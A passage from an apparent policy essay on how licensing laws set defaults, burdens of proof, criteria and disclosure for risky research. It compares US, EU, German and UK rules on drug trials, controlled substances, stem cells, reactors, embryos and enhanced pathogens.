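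The EU rules on clinical trials have moved in the same direction. Under a 2001 directive, a sponsor with a favourable opinion from an ethics committee could generally start if the national authority raised no objection within 60 days, but gene therapies and products containing genetically modified organisms needed written authorisation. A 2014 regulation, in use since 2022, replaced that system. The sponsor now files one application covering all the EU countries involved, and one of them, the reporting member state, leads the scientific assessment. The others can disagree with its conclusion only on a few listed grounds. If a country then misses the deadline for its own decision, the reporting state's conclusion becomes its decision, so silence still has a legal effect, but only after a regulator has read the application.

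The closest match to the virologist's project is a 2009 directive on genetically modified micro-organisms, a term that includes viruses. It divides laboratory work into four classes by risk:

- **Class 1 (no or negligible risk):** once the laboratory has notified the authority of its premises, it can start new projects without further notice.
- **Class 2 (low risk):** at premises new to such work, a project can start 45 days after notification unless the authority objects. At premises that the laboratory has already notified for this class or a higher one, it can start immediately.
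- **Classes 3 and 4 (moderate and high risk):** nobody can start without written consent. The authority has 45 or 90 days to decide, depending on the premises, but its silence is not consent.

An experiment to make a dangerous flu virus more transmissible would almost certainly fall into class 3 or 4. This system of classes is essentially the tiered arrangement that the earlier calculations supported.

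### Research with Schedule I drugs

Schedule I of the US Controlled Substances Act lists drugs, such as heroin and LSD, that the government considers prone to abuse and without accepted medical use. To study one, a researcher needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which acts for the Attorney General. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the Secretary of Health and Human Services first judges whether the researcher is competent and the protocol has merit. The Attorney General may then deny the registration "only on a ground specified" in a separate section.

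The U.S. Code's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration* lists those grounds, starting with a falsified application, a drug felony and the loss of a state licence. Another ground covers people whose past acts would make their registration inconsistent with the public interest. That gives the DEA some room to judge the applicant's conduct, but not the project. So the researcher has the burden of proof before the Secretary, but it then passes to the Attorney General, and a researcher who clears the first stage is nearly entitled to registration.

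The weakness of the DEA's regulations is that applicants must still wait for approval when officials miss their deadlines. The regulations allow 7 days to forward an application to the Secretary, 21 days for the Secretary to review a laboratory study and 10 days to issue the certificate, or 38 days in all. As director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, Nora Volkow told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration.

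In 2016 the Scottsdale Research Institute in Arizona applied to the DEA to grow marijuana for research. Growers need a manufacturer's registration, which under the U.S. Code's *Registration requirements* depends on whether it is "consistent with the public interest". This puts them in a weaker position than researchers. The DEA neither granted nor refused the application, and the institute had to sue to get any answer. The DEA took the first formal step in August 2019, after a federal appeals court had ordered it to respond to the lawsuit.

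In July 2025, the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) placed a whole class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, but it also eased research on Schedule I drugs generally by creating a quicker route. This route is open to projects on a drug that already has an FDA trial application and to projects that the health, defence or veterans' affairs department conducts or funds.

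A scientist already registered for research on Schedule I or II drugs can begin such a project "30 days after the date on which the practitioner sends a notice". In the notice, the scientist names the substance and the quantity, identifies the grant or FDA application, and shows that state law permits the work. The provision gives the Attorney General no grounds to object during the 30 days, so it is closer to a duty to notify than to a licence, and even more favourable to the researcher than the drug-trial rule. To stop the project, the Attorney General would presumably have to suspend or revoke the scientist's existing registration.

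The default is less favorable to newcomers. Within 45 days of a complete notice, the Attorney General must either register them or start a formal refusal by serving an order to show cause. The Act sets no consequence for missing this deadline, so a newcomer who hears nothing still has to wait.

Congress also set a default for research already under way when a substance is added to Schedule I. Any authority will face the same problem when it adds to its control list, as the US government did with the 1918 flu strain. A registered researcher already working on the substance has 90 days to apply for permission to study it, and can continue until she withdraws the application or the Attorney General serves an order to show cause. If the government does nothing, the work continues. That seems fair to researchers, but a legislature might not want the same rule for a virus only recently found to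 be dangerous.

### Stem cells in Germany: a ban with a right to an exception

Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 opens with a ban on importing or using human embryonic stem cells, but section 6 requires the authority to grant a research permit if the applicant meets the conditions (*die Genehmigung ist zu erteilen*, "the permit is to be granted").

The conditions are demanding. The cells must come from embryos left over from fertility treatment abroad and belong to cell lines that existed before 1 May 2007. The project must serve research goals of high importance, and scientists must already have answered its questions as far as possible with animal cells. It must also be likely that the expected knowledge can't be gained without embryonic cells. A central ethics commission gives an opinion on whether the project is ethically acceptable. The applicant does not quite have to prove all this,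 since section 5 requires only a scientifically reasoned case that the work is important and necessary.

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, must decide in writing within two months of receiving the complete file and the commission's opinion. If it misses that deadline, the application is not automatically approved, but German law generally allows applicants to sue an authority that has not decided within three months. The institute has issued more than a hundred permits.

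The Act mixes the two kinds of ban that German doctrine distinguishes, preventive and repressive. Its purpose looks repressive, because the legislature plainly disapproved of destroying embryos for research, but it gives applicants the entitlement to a licence that normally goes with a preventive ban. A legislature that disapproves of a field can therefore still promise a licence to anyone who meets strict conditions. An authority for dangerous research could do the same for its upper tier.

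### Research reactors in the United States and Germany

The language most favorable to research in any of these laws is in section 104(c) of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers research reactors. It requires the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to "impose only such minimum amount of regulation of the licensee" as it needs to protect the public and national security and to permit "widespread and diverse research and development".

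The instruction gives an applicant little to enforce, because it concerns how heavily the NRC regulates a licensee and creates no presumption that an applicant should get a licence. Section 104 allows the NRC to issue licences but does not require it to, and forbids a licence that in the NRC's opinion would be "inimical" to security or public health. If a case goes to a hearing, NRC rules normally put the burden of proof on the applicant. An applicant cannot start up a reactor just because the NRC has failed to reply, although an operator who applies for renewal at least 30 days before a licence expires can keep running until the NRC decides.

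Abilene Christian University in Texas applied in August 2022 to build a one-megawatt research reactor, a tiny fraction of a large power station's output. The NRC granted a construction permit 25 months later, in September 2024, but the university still needed a separate licence to operate the reactor. The design used molten salt, which was new to the NRC's reviewers, so they might well have approved an established design faster.

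At the other end of the range, Section 7 of Germany's Atomic Energy Act lets the authority grant a licence *only if* the applicant meets a list of conditions, including taking the precautions against damage that the state of science and technology requires. The authority has discretion to refuse even an applicant who meets them all.

The Constitutional Court upheld this discretion in the *Kalkar* decision of 1978, the same case in which it held that graver harms call for lower probabilities. The legislature wanted the discretion because special and unforeseen circumstances might make it necessary to refuse a licence that the authority would otherwise have to grant. That is a fair argument in any new field, where the people writing the conditions can't anticipate every hazard. But the discretion leaves applicants who have spent years and a lot of money preparing with no assurance of a licence,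 however good their application is.

Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in the mid-1980s, but it never ran. The state government did not issue the final operating permit, and the project's backers gave up in 1991. Germany has since stopped licensing new commercial power reactors, so section 7 now matters mainly for research reactors and other nuclear plants. A research reactor at the Technical University of Munich got its first partial licence in 1996 and its operating licence in 2003.

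### Does the default follow the size of the harm?

Within a single set of rules, riskier work usually faces a stricter default. The EU requires written consent for modified organisms in the two higher risk classes but not in the two lower ones, and its old clinical trial rules likewise singled out gene therapies for written consent.

The pattern does not hold between fields. A research reactor of a given size is about as dangerous in Texas as in Bavaria, yet the American statute calls for minimum regulation and the German one lets the authority refuse a fully qualified applicant. Embryonic stem cells in a dish pose no physical danger to the public, but German researchers need a permit to work with them, while an American company can begin giving an untested drug to people if the FDA has not objected. Fentanyl is lethal in milligram amounts, yet the law that tightened control of related substances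 also let some researchers start work after 30 days without waiting for approval.

Consent explains some of these differences better than the size of the harm. People in a drug trial have usually agreed to the risk, and when they have not, the FDA must give written authorisation. People who live near a reactor or a laboratory that holds class 4 viruses have not agreed to the risk, and in both cases the authority must give explicit approval. Earlier review matters too, since the fast Schedule I route relies on the FDA or a federal department already knowing about the project, and the EU trial rules rely on the reporting state's assessment. Neither factor explains the stem cell law, which is about the moral status of embryos.

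A handful of laws cannot establish a general rule, and legislatures presumably also respond to lobbying and the political mood. The American reactor provision, for example, dates from 1954, when Congress was eager to promote nuclear research. But none of these laws lets a new project start just because the authority has not responded, if an accident could harm large numbers of people who never agreed to the risk. They therefore offer no precedent for treating silence as approval for work on pandemic viruses.

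### Does a generous text bring quick approval?

Licensing laws that favour the applicant do not reliably produce quick decisions. A Schedule I researcher could be nearly entitled to a registration and still wait a year for it. The NRC has a duty to regulate as little as possible, yet Abilene Christian University still went through a two-year review. The law favours the applicant on the grounds for refusal in the first case and on the amount of regulation in the second, but in both it leaves the timing to the authority.

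The drug-trial rule does limit how long the authority can take, and more than nine in ten of the 2013 applications could proceed after 30 days. But much of the delay has moved to the period before the 30 days begin. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan by the US health department to speed up early trials, puts the average time between a sponsor's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and the application itself at 380 days. On that figure, the 30-day wait is only about 7 per cent of the time from the meeting request to the end of the FDA's review. Afterwards, approval by a hospital's or university's ethics board and contract negotiations can take up to another 13 months.

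Sponsors would need some of the 380 days under any system, because they have to make the drug and test it on animals. The department also has an interest in stressing the delay, because it wants to win back early trials from China and Australia. But the hold power does seem to cause part of the delay. According to FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), sponsors are unsure what the agency needs for a first trial and, fearing a hold, routinely send too much. HHS describes some companies submitting more than six months of data on a drug's stability, when data for the planned length of the trial would be enough. The department believes clearer requirements could save sponsors 6 to 12 months.

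This bears on the earlier argument that uncertainty makes researchers drop safe projects. Drug sponsors have about as favourable a default as any licensing law offers, but uncertainty about the requirements still delays them by months, and many respond by over-preparing. Academic virologists with less money might be more likely to give up.

Comparison with other countries also suggests that the deadline does not determine how quickly trials begin. HHS describes the American 30-day period as comparable to those in China and Australia, yet reports that Australian trials can begin within 70 days of a final protocol. The FDA is now trying to shorten the preparation stage. In September, FDA (2026) set out a pilot scheme in which outside research institutions will advise sponsors on their applications for first-in-human trials.

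The table gives the defaults in rough order, from the most to the least favourable to the applicant.

| Law | Who must prove what | Entitled once the conditions are met? | If the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Schedule I drugs, 2025 route for registered researchers | Researcher shows an FDA trial application or qualifying federal backing | Yes | Work can start 30 days after the notice |
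| US drug trials | Sponsor supplies the required information; FDA must find a ground for a hold | In effect, yes | Trial can start after 30 days |
| EU Services Directive | Provider shows that it meets the conditions | Yes | Approval, unless national law makes a public-interest exception |
| EU clinical trials | Sponsor satisfies the reporting state; other states need a listed ground to disagree | Largely | The reporting state's conclusion applies |
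| EU modified micro-organisms, class 2 at new premises | Researcher submits a risk assessment; authority must object | Left to national law | Work can start after 45 days |
| US Schedule I drugs, ordinary route | Researcher satisfies the health department; Attorney General needs a listed ground to refuse | In effect, yes | Researcher waits |
| German Stem Cell Act | Researcher makes a reasoned case that the work is important and necessary | Yes | Researcher waits, but can sue for a decision |
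| EU modified micro-organisms, classes 3 and 4 | Researcher satisfies the authority | Left to national law | Researcher waits |
| US research reactors, section 104(c) | Applicant shows that the reactor is safe | No | Applicant waits; existing reactors can keep running during renewal |
| German Atomic Energy Act, section 7 | Applicant shows that it has taken every required precaution | No | Applicant waits, but can sue for a decision |

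## Should the criteria be objective and fixed in advance?

An entitlement to a licence is of little use to applicants who can't tell whether they meet the conditions. Drug sponsors have this problem with the FDA, and they over-prepare as a result.

A criterion is objective if different reviewers would apply it in the same way. Ten reviewers will all agree on whether a flu strain is on a control list, but they may well disagree on whether the benefits of making it more transmissible outweigh the risks. An objective criterion can still be bad, as the US control list was while it omitted the 1918 flu strain. Fixing a criterion in advance does not help much if it is vague. If a city announces years ahead that it will refuse permits that threaten "good order", each official will still interpret the phrase differently.

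### What rules and standards cost

Lawyers treat this as a choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what is allowed, such as "no work on this virus outside a level 4 laboratory" (the most secure kind). A standard names a goal, such as "adequate containment", and leaves its application to whoever decides the case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically take more effort to write, because somebody has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards typically take more effort to use, because people have to work out what the standard means for them and an official then has to do the same.

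The choice therefore depends partly on how many cases there will be. Let a rule cost *R* to write and *r* per application, counting the applicant's time as well as the authority's, and let a standard cost *S* to write and *s* per application. For *n* applications, the rule is cheaper when

*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*

or, rearranged, when *n* > (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). Suppose a containment rule takes $2 million of expert time to write and a standard takes $200,000, while each application costs $1,000 under the rule and $10,000 under the standard. The rule pays for itself after 200 applications. The FDA's drug centre receives that many new applications in little more than five weeks. By contrast, the Maryland group's international tier would have covered only 185 American researchers, and they were not all doing the same experiment.

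Standards suit rare or novel research better than rules do, because whoever writes a rule has to research experiments that nobody may ever propose, and has to redo that work when the science changes.

These calculations leave out mistakes. A rule will catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, whereas a standard lets reviewers consider everything relevant, though they may judge it badly. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules over standards whose meaning is decided only after people act. This advantage is smaller under licensing, because the authority interprets the standard before the work begins. If a virologist misreads "adequate containment", she wastes the months she spent on her application, but the authority rejects it before she makes the virus.

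### What courts require of a permit

American courts have dealt with vague licensing criteria mainly in cases about speech. In 1963, the city commission of Birmingham, Alabama, could refuse march permits on grounds of "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience". When a representative of the minister Fred Shuttlesworth asked for a permit, Commissioner Connor answered, "I will picket you over to the City Jail". On Good Friday, Shuttlesworth helped lead 52 people on an orderly civil rights march, and police arrested them after four blocks for marching without a permit.

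In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Shuttlesworth's conviction and held that a law requiring a licence for speech is unconstitutional without "narrow, objective, and definite standards" to guide the licensing authority. The Court used the same phrase in *Bruen* (2022) to describe shall-issue gun laws.

Alabama's supreme court had tried to save the ordinance in 1967 by reading it as a traffic regulation, under which marchers would get a permit unless their march would unduly disturb the use of the streets. Such a reading can make a vague law constitutional. In 1941 the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a New Hampshire parade law with no written criteria, because the state's court had confined officials to questions of time, place and manner. But Birmingham's officials had not read their ordinance that way in 1963. A licensing authority that clarified its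 criteria only after refusing an applicant would be open to the same complaint.

Even clear criteria can fail if the procedure is bad. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a man had been convicted for showing a film at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it to the state censors. Maryland conceded that the film would have got a licence, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because exhibitors of rejected films had to go through a slow court process to get them approved. In the only reported case with a known timeline, the first ruling took four months and final victory on appeal took six.

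The Court laid down three safeguards. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Within a brief fixed period, he must either issue a licence or go to court to stop the showing. The court must then decide promptly. The justices did not trust the censors to weigh free expression fairly, "because the censor's business is to censor". They noted that Maryland's appeal court had reversed the board in every reported case.

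If these safeguards applied to virology, an authority with doubts about an untested strain would have to convince a judge within weeks or let the work begin. Even the US drug-trial rule doesn't go that far, since a sponsor whose trial is on hold has to make the case for proceeding.

European law requires similar clarity for permits unrelated to speech. In *Analir*, the European Court of Justice considered Spain's rule that shipping companies get authorisation before running services between its islands. Agence Europe's *Court sets out criteria applicable to national administrative authorisations* (2001) reported that this was the first time the court had told national judges how to test such a requirement. According to the summary on Lexploria, a legal research site, a country must show a real need for public service that free competition leaves unmet. The scheme must be necessary and proportionate,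 and its criteria must be objective, non-discriminatory and known to the companies in advance.

Article 10 of the EU Services Directive of 2006 requires the criteria for authorisation to be clear and unambiguous, objective, public in advance, accessible and non-discriminatory, and to serve an overriding public interest in a proportionate way. The authority must give full reasons for any refusal, and the applicant must be able to challenge it. Article 9 forbids an authorisation scheme if a milder measure would be enough, which it would not be if, for example, an inspection after the event would come too late. The risk of inspecting too late is also the main argument for licensing work on pandemic viruses.

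The list is useful for checking draft criteria even where the directive does not apply. A requirement for "a level 4 laboratory" passes easily, but one for "adequate containment" fails unless the authority also publishes what it considers adequate.

### Is an experiment a kind of speech?

An American virologist could rely on *Shuttlesworth* only if the First Amendment, which protects free speech, also protects her experiments. Williams writes in *Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern, Public Health and Safety* that this is unresolved, but that there is general agreement that the Amendment protects the communication of unclassified results. In Germany the question hardly arises, because the constitution explicitly protects freedom of research.

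Williams describes an NIH contract for research on an artificial heart that required government approval before the scientists could discuss preliminary results. Stanford University objected to the clause, lost the contract and sued. In 1991 a federal judge ordered the government to award Stanford the contract without the clause. The government had argued that early publicity might give patients "unwarranted hope", but the judge thought restricting publicity was a strange way to protect health. Preventing a pandemic is a much better reason to restrict communication. In 1979 another federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing details of how to build a nuclear weapon, reasoning that a mistake could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

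The longest argument about research itself concerns ethics committees. A US federal regulation called the Common Rule requires a committee, called an institutional review board, to approve most federally supported research on people before it starts. Hamburger (2004), in *The New Censorship*, argues that this amounts to licensing speech, which the First Amendment forbids. He compares the boards to the censors of seventeenth-century England, whose permission printers needed for every book and pamphlet. A professor needs a board's permission even to ask people about their political opinions. The government imposes the system mainly by attaching conditions to its support for research, and Hamburger thinks this only makes the censorship look milder.

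Defenders of the Common Rule reply that it does not target what researchers say, and that institutions accept it in return for funding. Chen (2015), in *Constitutional Analysis of Research Ethics Review Laws*, finds neither reply convincing. Many universities apply the requirement to all their research, whoever pays for it. The criteria are also so loose that a board could reject a project because its members disliked the researcher's views. One criterion is that the risks be reasonable in relation to the benefits, and the regulation does not limit boards to the criteria it lists.

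Chen nevertheless rejects Hamburger's conclusion that the whole system is unconstitutional. Chen argues that research, like a march, is a form of expression that can hurt or inconvenience other people, and courts allow permits for marches if officials have little discretion. An ethics board would likewise be acceptable if the law confined it to protecting participants' life, health, privacy and similar interests. Chen also wants researchers to be able to appeal, as they can to national committees in Denmark and Norway.

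The weak step is the claim that experiments deserve the same protection as speech. Chen argues that freedom to publish would mean little if the state could block the research beforehand. That is true, but the same reasoning would protect almost anything people do in order to have something to say. Reporters also need information, but that doesn't entitle them to burgle an office. In a case about the University of Minnesota's board, a federal court denied that there was any "substantive due process right" to do research on people. An American law on dangerous research might therefore be upheld with looser criteria than *Shuttlesworth* requires.

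Courts may not uphold every criterion. The authority might refuse a virologist a licence because her laboratory's air filters are inadequate, or because terrorists could learn from her paper. In the second case it objects to what she would tell the world rather than to what she does, and US courts are far more hostile to restrictions of that kind. A legislature could sensibly put containment and misuse in separate sections, so that the containment criteria survive if a court strikes down the others.

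### Which dangers may count

Evans and colleagues take two further limits from the law and philosophy of free speech. They are mainly concerned with censorship, but a licensing law could include both limits.

Evans and colleagues propose that science regulators use a sliding scale of justification, as US courts do for restrictions on speech. The courts uphold a restriction on the content of speech only if it serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and is the least restrictive means available. For restrictions on the time, place or manner of speech, an important interest is, roughly speaking, enough. Science regulators would likewise reserve the strict test for the most intrusive measures.

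Under such a scale, an authority could send the virologist to a more secure laboratory fairly freely. To refuse her outright, it would have to show that no condition, such as using a weakened strain or waiting for a vaccine, would be enough. Evans and colleagues see the agreement to withhold the botulinum toxin sequence as closer to a time-and-place restriction, because it lasted only until there was an antitoxin. The proposed cuts to the H5N1 papers had no foreseeable end.

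The scale doesn't make the decision objective, since two virologists could disagree about whether a weakened strain would answer the research question, but it does require reviewers to consider alternatives before they refuse. "Least restrictive" should not mean that the authority has to accept a condition that removes only nine-tenths of the risk of a pandemic just because it is less restrictive than a refusal.

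The other limit concerns which dangers the authority may consider, and comes from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. In 1972 he argued that a liberal state may ban instructions for making bombs from household materials, but not speeches in favour of revolution, even if both lead to violence. Citizens could accept the first ban and still think of themselves as people who decide what to believe, but not the second, because the government would be protecting them from being persuaded. Scanlon later revised the theory, but Evans and colleagues use the original version.

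For research, the test lets a regulator cite the danger that somebody will use technical data to start a pandemic, because every reasonable person recognises that danger whatever their politics. It excludes dangers that exist only from one political standpoint. Evans and colleagues give the example of officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency who tried to suppress climate change data in 2003. Under a simple cost-benefit analysis, an official could present political embarrassment as a harm.

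Critics can object that people disagree about what is reasonable. Evans and colleagues answer that anyone who wants dual-use research regulated already agrees that indiscriminate killing is unacceptable. That seems right, but the test settles little. In 2011 nobody doubted that an H5N1 pandemic would be a catastrophe. Scientists disagreed about how likely the experiments were to cause one and how much good they would do, and Scanlon's test has no bearing on either question. The statute should use the test to list a few harms that can justify refusal, and the authority still needs criteria for judging whether a project risks causing them.

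### Britain's embryo authority

Britain has licensed individual projects in a contested field of research for longer than any other country. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, it is a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The law is a good guide to how criteria work in practice, but not to which dangers should count, because it exists for moral reasons rather than for public safety.

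The Act, as Parliament amended it in 2008, names eight main purposes for research. They include learning about serious disease, improving infertility treatment, understanding miscarriage and increasing knowledge of how embryos develop. The Authority can license a project only if it considers the work "necessary or desirable" for a permitted purpose, and only if the project needs human embryos. A licence covers one project and lasts at most three years.

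Nobody can get a licence to keep an embryo beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Once it has formed, the embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Breaking the limit carries up to ten years in prison.

| Criterion | Rule or judgement? |
|---|---|
| No embryo kept beyond 14 days or the primitive streak | Rule |
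| No research embryo placed in a woman | Rule |
| Donors have consented in writing | Rule |
| Project serves a permitted purpose | Mostly a rule, though "serious" disease needs some judgement |
| Work is "necessary or desirable" for that purpose | Judgement |
| Project needs human embryos | Judgement, with advice from peer reviewers |
| Premises and the person in charge are suitable | Judgement, after an inspection |

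The rules set limits, and the Authority uses its judgement within them. The list of purposes restricts less than it seems to, because almost any competent study of embryos will increase knowledge of how they develop. Much therefore depends on whether a project needs human embryos. The Authority has to judge this, but scientists can help because they know whether mouse embryos or stem cells would give the same answer. The question is also much narrower than whether the research is worthwhile overall.

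Applicants also need approval from a research ethics committee. The Authority sends the proposal to outside peer reviewers and inspects the laboratory, and a licence committee then decides. It publishes the minutes, so later applicants can see what persuaded the committee and what worried it. A refused applicant must get reasons, can ask an appeals committee to decide afresh, and can then go to court on a point of law.

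The best-known test of these criteria came in January 2016, when the committee considered an application from Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London. She asked to add genome editing to her existing licence so that she could disable genes in human embryos one at a time and find out which ones they need in their first week. Her proposed technique, CRISPR–Cas9, did not exist when Parliament wrote or amended the Act, but the committee could assess it under the existing law. It asked its usual questions about purpose and necessity, accepted that editing was a justified way to study what the genes do, and approved the work on condition that an ethics committee did so too.

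A rule could easily have blocked the project. The 1990 Act prohibited researchers from altering the genes of any cell in an embryo, and Parliament lifted that ban for research only in 2008. If the ban had remained, the committee would have had to reject the project, however good the science was.

The Authority licenses perhaps a few dozen research projects at a time and seems to have refused very few outright. On Kaplow's reasoning, case-by-case judgement is practical for so few projects. The rarity of refusals could mean that the criteria are clear enough for scientists to screen their own projects, or that the committee is lenient. Outsiders can form a view from the published minutes, but not from a count of approvals alone.

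For 25 years the 14-day limit hardly restricted research, because nobody could keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams reported growing them for about 13 days, and the limit became a real constraint. In 2023 the Authority proposed changes to the Act that would let regulation adapt more easily to new science, and in 2024 it recommended extending the limit to 28 days. Only Parliament can change the limit. This makes it slow to change when science advances, but also more credible to people who dislike embryo research, because the Authority cannot quietly relax it.

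Dangerous research has no obvious counterpart to the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Anybody can count the days, but virologists can't measure how transmissible a virus will be before they make it. Rules for pathogens therefore have to rely on what reviewers can observe in advance, such as the strain, the technique and the laboratory, and these track the danger less closely.

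### When the danger is new

The main objection to fixed criteria is that they miss whatever nobody has thought of yet, which is also the objection the Maryland group raised against lists. Evans and colleagues report that by 2010 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity and others were already saying that a list of pathogens was the wrong basis for regulating dual-use research.

British embryo law had the same problem. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but cloning, the method that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 campaigners persuaded the High Court that cloned human embryos fell outside the Act, so nobody needed a licence to make one. Parliament rushed through a law against placing such an embryo in a woman. Higher courts later read the definition broadly enough to close the gap. A similar gap exists for embryo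 models, which scientists grow from stem cells without egg or sperm. British researchers adopted a voluntary code for them in 2024, and the Authority has asked for legal powers to regulate them.

Both gaps were in the trigger. The criteria for granting a licence worked well for genome editing, which was at least as novel. It therefore makes sense to treat the trigger and the criteria differently. The trigger has to be a rule, because people must be able to tell whether they are committing a crime, and the legislature should give somebody the power to add to it quickly. The criteria can be looser, because an applicant who misunderstands them risks a refusal, not a prison sentence.

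Looser criteria would again let officials refuse whatever they dislike, as in Birmingham. Published guidance is one remedy. The UK embryo authority has to maintain a code of practice, which it can revise much faster than Parliament can amend an Act. For pathogens, guidance could serve as a rule for routine projects by specifying which laboratories and precautions will normally count as adequate for which strains, and as a standard for unusual projects by letting applicants show that something else is just as safe.

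Precedent can also gradually turn a general standard into specific rules, without anybody having to imagine every case beforehand. Once an authority has decided that a certain way of weakening a virus makes an experiment acceptable, the next applicant can rely on that decision. But this requires a steady flow of similar applications, and the most dangerous experiments are few and varied. The authority must also publish its decisions and the reasons for them, which is difficult when the reasons describe how to make a weapon.

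A duty to give reasons works even for the first case of its kind. Commissioner Connor would still have disliked civil rights marches, but he would have had to write down a ground that a court could examine. An authority that refuses to license research should name the harm, explain how the project could lead to it and say why no condition would be enough, rather than just call the project "contrary to the public interest".

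Reviewers will still sometimes find a danger that none of their criteria covers. The law could let them withhold a licence for a fixed period, say six months, if they describe the danger in writing, to the applicant alone if necessary. Before the period ends, the authority would have to adopt a criterion that covers the danger or decide the application under the existing ones. The delay would be hard on the applicant, but she would know how long it could last, and any new criterion would help later applicants know what to expect.

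## How much of the criteria and reasons can be made public?

Published reasons help later applicants, but the reason for refusing an experiment may also help someone who wants to do it in secret. The authority can decide separately how much to publish of the criteria, the applications, the reasons for decisions and the reviewers' names, because each carries different risks.

### What is in the files

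The case for publishing the criteria is strongest, because researchers need them to screen their own projects. But detailed criteria also show people how to stay just outside them, and may reveal which experiments the experts fear most.

Applications are harder to publish in full. People who live near a laboratory have an interest in knowing what goes on there, and other scientists might spot a danger or suggest a safer method. But an application may contain the laboratory's security arrangements, the experimental protocol and an unpublished idea that a rival could use. A short public summary giving the institution, the purpose and the containment level would tell people most of what they have a legitimate interest in knowing.

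The rest of the application needs legal protection. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anybody can request unclassified records from a federal agency unless one of nine exemptions applies. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains that this includes information the government holds but does not own, though officials need not collect records that only the researcher has. So a virologist's protocol could become easier to obtain once she sent it to a licensing authority. The exemption for trade secrets might not help her, because in 1974 a federal appeals court held that it did not cover the research designs in academics' grant applications. A licensing statute should therefore expressly exempt hazardous methods from disclosure.

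Publishing the reasons for decisions does the most to keep an authority consistent, because applicants can compare their treatment with that of others. It is also the most dangerous kind of disclosure, because a proper explanation of a refusal includes how the project could lead to harm, which a malicious reader would want to know. The UK embryo authority can publish its minutes partly because the information in them could not help anyone cause an epidemic.

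Publishing reviewers' names matters mainly because it lets outsiders check for conflicts of interest, since the few people who understand a dangerous experiment are often the applicant's rivals or collaborators. But named reviewers may face threats, and may be less frank about a powerful colleague's work. One compromise is to publish the names of everyone in the reviewer pool, with their qualifications and interests, but not who reviewed which project.

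### What could a malicious reader learn?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. A licensing decision can be hazardous even if it contains no instructions, because readers can learn from it which approaches to try. Suppose 100 approaches to making a weapon look plausible to an outsider and only 5 would work. Somebody who tries them in random order needs about 17 attempts on average to find one that works. If published refusals point to 10 approaches, of which 4 would work, the average falls to about 2.

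An attacker could also learn from published reasons what they would otherwise need a laboratory to find out, for example if the authority gives its expert opinion that a modified virus would probably escape existing vaccines. Several decisions that are harmless separately may reveal a method when read together. If the authority explains every refusal except those of the most dangerous projects, the missing explanations show which projects those are. It would do better to decide in advance which details to leave out of every decision.

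General criteria give away much less. The US government's 2012 policy on dual-use research openly listed 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Anybody interested in biological weapons could have guessed most of these. An authority can usually name the effect it wants to prevent without describing the methods that would produce it.

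Withholding too much is also dangerous, because scientists who never hear about a hazard may stumble into it, as the mousepox researchers did. Somebody therefore has to weigh each disclosure. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) propose a method for RAND, the American research institute where they work. Reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales and place the research in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. The category determines whether the institute publishes freely, leaves out sensitive methods or data, or in rare cases stops the project. An authority could score its own draft decisions in a similar way. The scores would still be guesses, but reviewers would at least have to say whether they were worried about a likely small harm or an unlikely enormous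 one.

### The US review of enhanced pathogens

From 2017, the US health department (HHS) required an extra review before funding research that was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning dangerous, highly transmissible pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or virulent. The review was a condition of funding, not a licence, and the reviewers' recommendations did not bind the funding agency.

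GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how closed the process was.

| | What HHS published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Eight, from scientific soundness to ethics | How reviewers applied them |
| Applications | A description of each project, once an agency had decided to fund it | Proposals without funding |
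| Reasons | Nothing on individual proposals | How reviewers reached their recommendations |
| Reviewers | The disciplines that the group should include | Names and qualifications |

By September 2022, the group had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza. Two were projects from 2013 that a government funding pause had interrupted in 2014, and both resumed after the review. The group found the third acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers had switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. By comparison, NIH had identified 21 projects with experiments covered by the 2014 pause, which used a different definition.

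It is hard to say whether three referrals were too few, because the group could review only what a funding agency sent it and HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean either that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not or that it was certain. NIH officials considered the wording clear enough. Yet the NIH institute that made all three referrals had written its own guidance on when to refer a project, and told staff to refer doubtful cases.

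HHS officials defended the secrecy as a way to protect staff from threats, keep discussion frank and protect applicants' intellectual property. These reasons are respectable, but they do not include a risk that openness would help somebody make a weapon. GAO pointed out that NIH already publishes how it selects reviewers for ordinary grants and how they score applications. Because HHS withheld the review group's composition, even GAO's auditors could not judge whether it had the right expertise. GAO recommended that HHS define the vague phrase and publish non-sensitive information about the reviewers and their methods.

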